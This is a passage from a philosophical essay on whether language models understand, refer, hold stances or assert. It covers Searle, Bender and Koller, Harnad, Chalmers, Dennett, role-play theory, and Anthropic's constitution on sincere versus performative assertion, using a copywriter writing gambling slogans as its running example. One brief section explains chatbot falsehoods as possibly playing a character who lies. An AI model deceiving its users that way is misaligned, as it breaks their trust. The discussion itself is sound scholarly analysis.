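In 1980, John Searle, who also proposed the sincerity condition for speech acts, described the best-known version of the first complaint. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands nothing he writes. He could write the Chinese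 for "She probably doesn't approve of gambling" without knowing that anyone had asked about gambling. Searle argued that computers also manipulate symbols only by their form, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this proves little, because he would be running a second system whose thoughts he can't access. Both sides are relying on intuitions about an impossible case, since nobody could memorise a rulebook that long.

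*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Searle also never explained what he meant by understanding. The paper asks whether a machine's internal states can be about things in the world, regardless of whether the machine understands anything. This is the relevant question for the copywriter, because a model could represent her stance in this sense without understanding her as a friend would.

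In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the objection to language models with a thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one castaway. It has never seen a coconut or a tree, so its signals about them seem to mean nothing, even if the other castaway never notices the change. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that nobody could recover those intentions from form alone.

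Bender and Koller expected the octopus in their thought experiment to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible answers to questions like this. These answers count against the prediction but not the main argument, since the octopus might give perfect answers without understanding them.

Bender and Koller's octopus argument is weaker for stance than for physical objects such as coconuts. Suppose one castaway keeps writing, "I only cook crab because you like it." The octopus has no contact with crabs, but it does with the castaway, whose attitudes shape the signals it receives. Once it starts answering, it can also test a guess about him, for example by telling him that he needn't cook crab tonight and seeing whether he sounds relieved. Bender and Koller's claim that form alone reveals no intentions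 depends on the learner having no way to test its guesses. The claim therefore applies better to a model that has only read text than to one that has also had feedback on its replies.

### Does meaning need perception?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry would lead only to more characters, in a "merry-go-round" of symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem and proposed connecting some of the symbols to perception. A system could then learn "horse" from seeing horses and define other words, such as "zebra", using words like "horse" and "stripes".

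Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that perception alone doesn't explain how a system's internal states come to be about things in the world. If a machine connects the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse, it has linked one internal state to another, and we still have to explain what makes the image about horses. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does, and a network trained on recordings from millions of people until it can continue any of them convincingly. This network would connect "horse" to sights, sounds and the feel of a saddle, but like a language model, it would have learned only from records of people's contact with the world. If a language model's states aren't about anything, adding a camera won't necessarily make them about something.

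"The Vector Grounding Problem" uses the term referential grounding for whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. Harnad could answer that images of horses are connected to horses because horses cause them. But then the causal history matters more than the perception, and text has a causal history too.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, base their reply to the sceptics on this history. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, because Gödel proved this, not Peano.

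Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and that sentence was wrong. He still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can make false statements about elms, because they use the word for whatever tree the experts mean. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model might refer to Peano in the same way as Luke, if it counts as a member of the community that uses the name.

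The main objection is that membership in a linguistic community requires intentions. Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, held that a speaker who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as her source did. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need some implicit intention to follow their community's usage, and they leave open whether models can have one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two replies. Koch argues that a model's design substitutes for the intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that reference doesn't require the intention, because people can pass on a name by mechanical repetition.

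Neither answer easily covers new names. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models seem able to name things they have just made, such as part of a picture drawn with keyboard characters, and these names have no earlier use for the models to inherit.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say he can refer to Peano. The example is good evidence that reference doesn't require seeing or touching things, but Izzy has a human brain and presumably still has other kinds of experience, such as loneliness and fear.

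Mandelkern and Linzen also limit their claim to the words a model produces and don't argue that the model itself refers to anything. The history of a word's use can explain why "casino" in a model's summary refers to casinos, but not why some pattern of activations would represent the copywriter as disapproving of them, because her attitude doesn't depend on how earlier speakers used her words.

### What training could make an internal state about

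A representation can be wrong, unlike smoke, which carries information about fire but can't be mistaken about it. Theories of content are meant to explain how such errors are possible. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a brain state caused mostly by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog would never make a mistake. Many philosophers therefore appeal to function. If evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, it represents flies, and it is wrong when a bee triggers it.

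Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's states such functions. Predicting the next word isn't enough by itself, because the standard of success is another piece of text. But developers also train chatbots on feedback from human raters, whom they often tell to prefer truthful answers. The model then acquires the function of producing statements that match the world, and a false statement counts as a failure. The model's contact with the world is indirect, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written.

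A weakness of this reply is that raters reward what they believe to be true. If most of them believe a popular myth, a model that repeats it scores better. The model's function could therefore be to match the facts or to match what raters believe, which is the same problem as in the frog example. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a system can have a function and often fail at it, as when prey animals flee from noises that pose no threat because false alarms do them little harm. This explains errors once we know the function, but it doesn't tell us which function the training produced.

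For stance, the raters are sometimes better placed. A copywriter who rates a gambling slogan knows what she wanted it for, so her feedback could favour states that carry information about her purpose. It is less clear whether her feedback would favour states that represent her attitude to gambling, since the slogan can be good whether or not she approves of it. Training would need consequences that depend on her attitude to give a state the function of representing it. For example, the model might lose reward for later recommending a casino hotel for her holiday if she disapproves of gambling.

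This theory also affects how to interpret the experiments on activations. Even when probes and steering both succeed, researchers can't call a pattern wrong without some account of what it is supposed to do.

On another theory, a concept gets its content from its connections to other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meaning because of how they relate to other ideas, although nobody can point to either. Text contains a lot of evidence about these relations. Endorsement seems to get its meaning this way too, since a person who endorses gambling will usually defend it, and others will call her a hypocrite if she campaigns to ban it.

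Millière and Buckner raise several problems for this view. If a concept's meaning depends on the whole web, changing any part of the web could change every meaning. Associations between words may also only imitate the inferences that are supposed to give concepts their meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that many different webs could be equally coherent, so something besides coherence has to connect one of them to the actual world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) combines the two approaches. It proposes that people's practice of referring to things leaves traces in how words relate to each other, and that training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside a model.

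### Theories that tie content to consciousness

Some philosophers think that function and history can never be enough to make a state about something. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that the basic kind of aboutness comes from conscious experience. On their view, marks on paper are about things only because conscious people interpret them.

Their best argument is about how precise thoughts can be. Whatever causes a thought about a rabbit also causes a thought about a collection of attached rabbit parts, and the two thoughts would lead to much the same behaviour. Yet a person who thinks about a rabbit seems to be thinking about the rabbit, not its parts. If the thought's causes and its effects on behaviour can't explain the difference, perhaps the experience of having the thought does.

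The copywriter's case has the same difficulty. A pattern of activations that correlates with disapproval of gambling also correlates with declining trips to Las Vegas and with being the kind of person who says "for work". A phenomenal theorist would say that if the model isn't conscious, nothing makes the pattern about her disapproval rather than either of the other two.

One reply is that the copywriter still believes casinos are harmful while in dreamless sleep, so a belief can have content without any current experience. The phenomenal theorist can answer that her belief is connected to what she would consciously think if she woke up, and that an unconscious model has no such connection. Another reply is that experience may not supply the missing precision, since a mental picture of a rabbit looks the same as a mental picture of its attached parts. Phenomenal theorists then have to claim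 that thinking has an experience of its own, beyond images and inner speech, which many philosophers doubt.

Even if the phenomenal theory is correct, an unconscious model could have a state that varies with the copywriter's attitude and guides its predictions about her. The theory would imply that this state isn't a representation in the full sense, but not that the model would give a worse answer about her weekend.

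Whether thought needs the senses is a different question from whether it needs consciousness. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that there could be "pure thinkers" that have never been able to sense anything or form images. His example is a system that thinks only about arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This doesn't seem contradictory, and he finds no good reason to think it impossible. Such a thinker could still be conscious, so the argument counts against Harnad more than against Horgan and Tienson.

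Chalmers doesn't claim that language models are pure thinkers. They receive inputs, and he aims only to rebut one argument against them. He also accepts that pure thinkers would have limits. The concept of red plausibly depends partly on what red looks like, while the concept of two doesn't seem to depend on any sense. A model that lacks the experience of disapproval may lack an important part of the concept if disapproval is like red, but may be missing very little if it is like two.

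### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth learn about colour without seeing it, so they provide some evidence about what a missing experience takes away. They are an imperfect comparison for language models, because they have bodies, feelings, other senses and a lifetime of conversation with people who care whether they understand. If a blind person has a particular kind of knowledge about colour, that shows the knowledge doesn't depend on sight, but it doesn't prove that a model could have it too.

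In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked blind and sighted people how similar various colours were. The blind participants' answers produced something close to the usual colour wheel, with orange near red and far from blue. Later studies found more variation among blind people than among sighted people.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child, Kelli, in the early 1980s. She knew that colour words apply to physical objects and not to ideas. When someone told her to look up, she reached up with her hands, but she understood that her mother looked at things with her eyes. She could therefore represent a way of perceiving that she did not have.

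Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2019 that blind and sighted adults disagreed more about the colours of animals than about features such as their shape. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly from what others tell them, since colour is easy to put into words. In 2021 the group asked about the reasons behind colours. Blind and sighted adults agreed that two lemons or two stop signs probably share a colour, while two cars may well differ. They also made similar judgements about invented objects on an imaginary island, which nobody could have described to them before. They agreed less about the colours of particular things.

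Andrew Connolly and colleagues (2007) found a subtler difference when they asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar various fruits and vegetables were. Although the task didn't mention colour, it influenced the sighted participants' judgments. Blind participants didn't use colour automatically, even when they knew the colours.

So people without sight don't know what red looks like, miss some facts about particular objects, and compare things by colour less often. They still know much of how colours relate to each other and understand well why things have the colours they do.

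Text-only models seem to learn some of the same structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022), who showed GPT-3 some colour names with the numbers computers use to display them. The model then did well at giving the numbers for other colours. Many web pages list colour names beside these numbers, so memory may explain part of its success. If a study similar to the work on lemons and stop signs asked about invented objects, a model's success would be harder to explain by memory.

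### Is a disclaimer more like a number or a colour?

Writing "I'm not an expert, but" in a letter is itself an act of disclaiming, so a model's training text contains a huge number of real disclaimers, along with replies from people who accepted them, mocked them or later held them against the speaker. By contrast, text can describe the colour red or a headache but can't contain either one.

The features that make "I don't gamble" a disclaimer are also mostly public. Someone could learn which conclusion it blocks, and what the copywriter's colleague can hold her to, without having any particular sensation. Endorsement doesn't always involve much feeling either, as when a committee member accepts a new parking policy as the best of three dull options.

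Still, people rely partly on experience when they use and interpret disclaimers. The copywriter may say "I don't gamble" because she is ashamed of the campaign, and a listener who has felt ashamed of a job may quickly see how much it bothers her. Text also leaves out the pause before the remark, the tone and the wrinkled nose, and a model can learn little from it about speakers who felt uneasy and said nothing.

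The fruit experiment suggests that a model without such experience might correctly answer that people sometimes disclaim things out of shame, yet fail to consider shame when deciding how to phrase a question about the campaign. To test this, researchers could ask a model and a group of people which of several speakers would most dislike a follow-up question, without mentioning shame or embarrassment. They would also need to ask about shame directly, to check that the model had the relevant knowledge. If the model did well only on the direct questions, that would fit the idea that missing experience mainly affects the use of knowledge, but it wouldn't prove the idea, because models also fail to use what they know for other reasons.

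Disclaiming a statement seems to require less human experience than understanding colour or pain, and recognising a speaker's role seems to require even less. Understanding how strongly a person feels about gambling may require more experience than either disclaiming or recognising a role.

### Playing a character or being one

A model that could represent everyone else's stance might still not have its own. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the related point that a model able to refer to things wouldn't necessarily intend to assert, persuade or deceive.

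Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can say the character "knows" or "wants" something without attributing human traits to the underlying model. They use this idea to explain apparent deception. A chatbot that says something false may be making up an answer, playing an honest character but relying on outdated information (for example, because its training ended before the last World Cup final), or playing a character who lies.

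They also describe a chatbot as keeping many possible characters open and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on. In a game of twenty questions, for example, the chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, which suggests that it never chose one.

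The same test works for opinions. A user could ask whether casinos should be legal and generate the reply ten times. Five yeses and five noes would suggest that the chatbot had no settled answer before it replied. Ten yeses would show that its answer is consistent, but not that it endorses the answer, since an actor can also repeat the same lines every night without believing them.

However, an actor has a life outside the theatre. The man who plays Iago has his own opinion of jealousy, and his friends can ask him about it. If a chatbot has nothing comparable behind its character, the word "playing" may be misleading. Chalmers's distinction between playing a character and realising one, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore matters. A system that realises a character actually has the states that make up the character, at least in some reduced sense.

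Chalmers introduces "quasi-beliefs" to describe that reduced sense. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can sensibly be interpreted as showing that belief, whether or not it has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him admitting that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat. By this standard, an assistant that consistently discourages people in debt from gambling has something like a quasi-stance against it.

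Congdon objects that if he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse immediately. He thinks a state that one prompt can reverse is better described as a prediction about what to say in that context than as a psychological state. One response is to attribute quasi-beliefs to something smaller than the model. Chalmers attributes them to a thread, the series of computations that share one conversation's memory. A commenter on the blog pauldfr similarly treats each conversation as roughly its own agent, and suggests that looking for one set of beliefs per model has made role-play seem more important than it is.

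This works well when two users talk to two different characters, but less well when one user asks for a villain halfway through a conversation. In the second case, it would help to check what stays the same after the switch. Suppose the villain praises roulette, and the user then mentions that she can't pay her rent. If the assistant stops playing the villain and warns her, its behaviour fits an assistant that has its own quasi-stance and was playing a role. If the villain urges her to bet the rent, and does so however she raises the subject, the villain has replaced the assistant, and "realising" is the better word. The persona experiments found both patterns in truth readings. The readings changed little when models spoke as Darwin but reversed during the conversation about chakras, although they may not measure belief.

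### Treating a model as if it had beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do: from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He called the third the intentional stance, where "stance" means the observer's method, not the system's attitude. Dennett thought that if this assumption reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs in the only sense that matters, and it is a mistake to look for belief behind the behaviour. Chalmers uses almost the same test but claims only that it identifies quasi-beliefs.

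*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that language models have beliefs and desires in Dennett's sense, because attributing these to them helps us predict their behavior. Saying that a hammer wants to hit nails adds nothing to what we know from its design. But knowing about layers and graphics cards hardly helps a user predict a language model's next reply, while assuming that the model is trying to answer the question helps a great deal. Dennett similarly wrote that any Martians clever enough to reach Earth would have beliefs and desires in his sense, whatever their insides were like.

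Readers of the essay raised two good objections. The first was that we also say a thermostat "wants" to keep a room warm, but we don't expect it to make plans. The word leads us to expect different behavior from a thermostat than from a person, and nobody yet knows what it should lead us to expect from a language model. The second was that models still have "shocking gaps", such as invented facts, where treating them as sensible believers suddenly stops working. The essay discusses GPT-4, and newer models may have fewer gaps, so testers can check again how reliably this approach predicts each model's behavior.

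A test of an assistant's view of gambling would cover different kinds of task. Someone who assumes that the assistant disapproves might predict that it will answer a question about betting systems cautiously, review a casino hotel less enthusiastically and suggest adding spending limits to a betting app. If these predictions hold across many wordings, the assumption is useful. If the assistant is cautious only when the word "gambling" appears, a simpler rule about that word would predict its behaviour just as well.

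### Can a machine assert anything?

Taking a public stance usually involves assertion, which commits the speaker to what they say. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it talks to can sanction it for errors. A model with only its initial training fails the first condition, because its function is to continue text. Further training for correctness may be enough to meet that condition, but they argue that such models still fail the second.

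It isn't obvious what should count as a sanction for a chatbot. Users can stop trusting it or give its answer a thumbs-down, and developers may later use those ratings in training. But the retrained model typically has no record of the conversation, and nothing suggests that the rating matters to it as a lost reputation matters to a person. If the roulette player's colleagues find out about her weekends, she still has to work with them.

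Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to take on responsibility for defending it if challenged, and to allow others to rely on it. A chatbot can give reasons when a user challenges it, but that isn't the same as being responsible for them, particularly if it would defend the opposite claim just as readily. Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues on partly Kantian grounds that speech acts require a kind of agency that current models lack.

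Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) suggest a middle category, "proto-assertion", based on how assertion develops in children. A two-year-old who says "Doggy gone" tells her parents something, though they wouldn't hold her to it as they would an adult. The comparison fits how people use chatbots, since they often rely on what a chatbot tells them without thinking it owes them anything. But a child becomes fully responsible for what she says by living with people who correct her, and it is unclear what would do this for a model.

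*Pragmatics beyond Humans* (2026) criticizes such theories on different grounds, calling them anthropocentric, and recommends probabilistic ones, particularly the Rational Speech Act model. That model may well describe how a system interprets or chooses words, but it doesn't settle the dispute over assertion because it includes no variable for who has to answer for those words.

### Who is the principal of a model's sentence?

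Goffman's roles help to separate the cases. The table applies them to four sentences that a model might write.

| Sentence | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slogan that the copywriter requested | Whoever reads the advertisement | The model, with any edits she makes | The casino |
| A company chatbot's answer about refunds | The chatbot | The chatbot, or the staff who wrote the text | The company |
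| A defence of the ether by "Darwin" | The model | The model | Darwin, within the role-play |
| "Casinos do more harm than good", as the assistant's own view | The model | The model | Disputed |

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal decided a case similar to the refund answer. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt. Because the commitment was the company's, the tribunal didn't need to decide whether the chatbot believed or asserted anything.

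Butlin and Viebahn discuss similar cases as proxy assertions, which people or organisations make through a machine. A government does something comparable through a press secretary. But the government normally knows roughly what she will say, whereas a company may never see a particular sentence its chatbot produces. The company's responsibility is closer to an employer's for what a shop assistant tells a customer.

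The principal is harder to identify in the last row. The developer trained the assistant and may be liable for some of what it writes, but the sentence about casinos doesn't necessarily express its opinion. The assistant might be the principal if it has a stable quasi-stance, though it can't pay compensation or face a customer it misled. Or the sentence may have no principal, like a proverb in a fortune cookie.

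The question is difficult partly because holding a position and answering for it can be separate, as they were for the secret roulette player. With a chatbot, they may even fall to different parties, since a company can answer for a sentence that expresses the assistant's view, if it expresses anyone's. The commitment can also pass to a user. If the copywriter pastes the sentence into a letter to her newspaper and signs it, she becomes the principal, whatever the model's position was.

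Developers have to decide how their models should behave before philosophers settle these questions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, in which Claude presents something as true in its own voice. The rules don't cover performative assertions, such as a persuasive essay, one side of a debate or a part in a role-play that the user has set up, so Claude can write "Your lucky night starts here" for the copywriter without lying to her. Claude may also explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it.

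The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. It isn't evidence that Claude has views that its sincere assertions express, or that Claude always distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones.

The rule also works only if the audience can tell which kind of assertion it is getting. The copywriter knows that the slogan isn't Claude's advice, but a gambler who finds the same line on a website may not. A user can also switch from one kind to the other mid-conversation. If she has asked Claude to play a casino boss and then writes, "Seriously, could roulette clear my debts?", she is now asking Claude itself. Claude can answer her honestly without having an opinion about gambling, but only if it recognises the switch.
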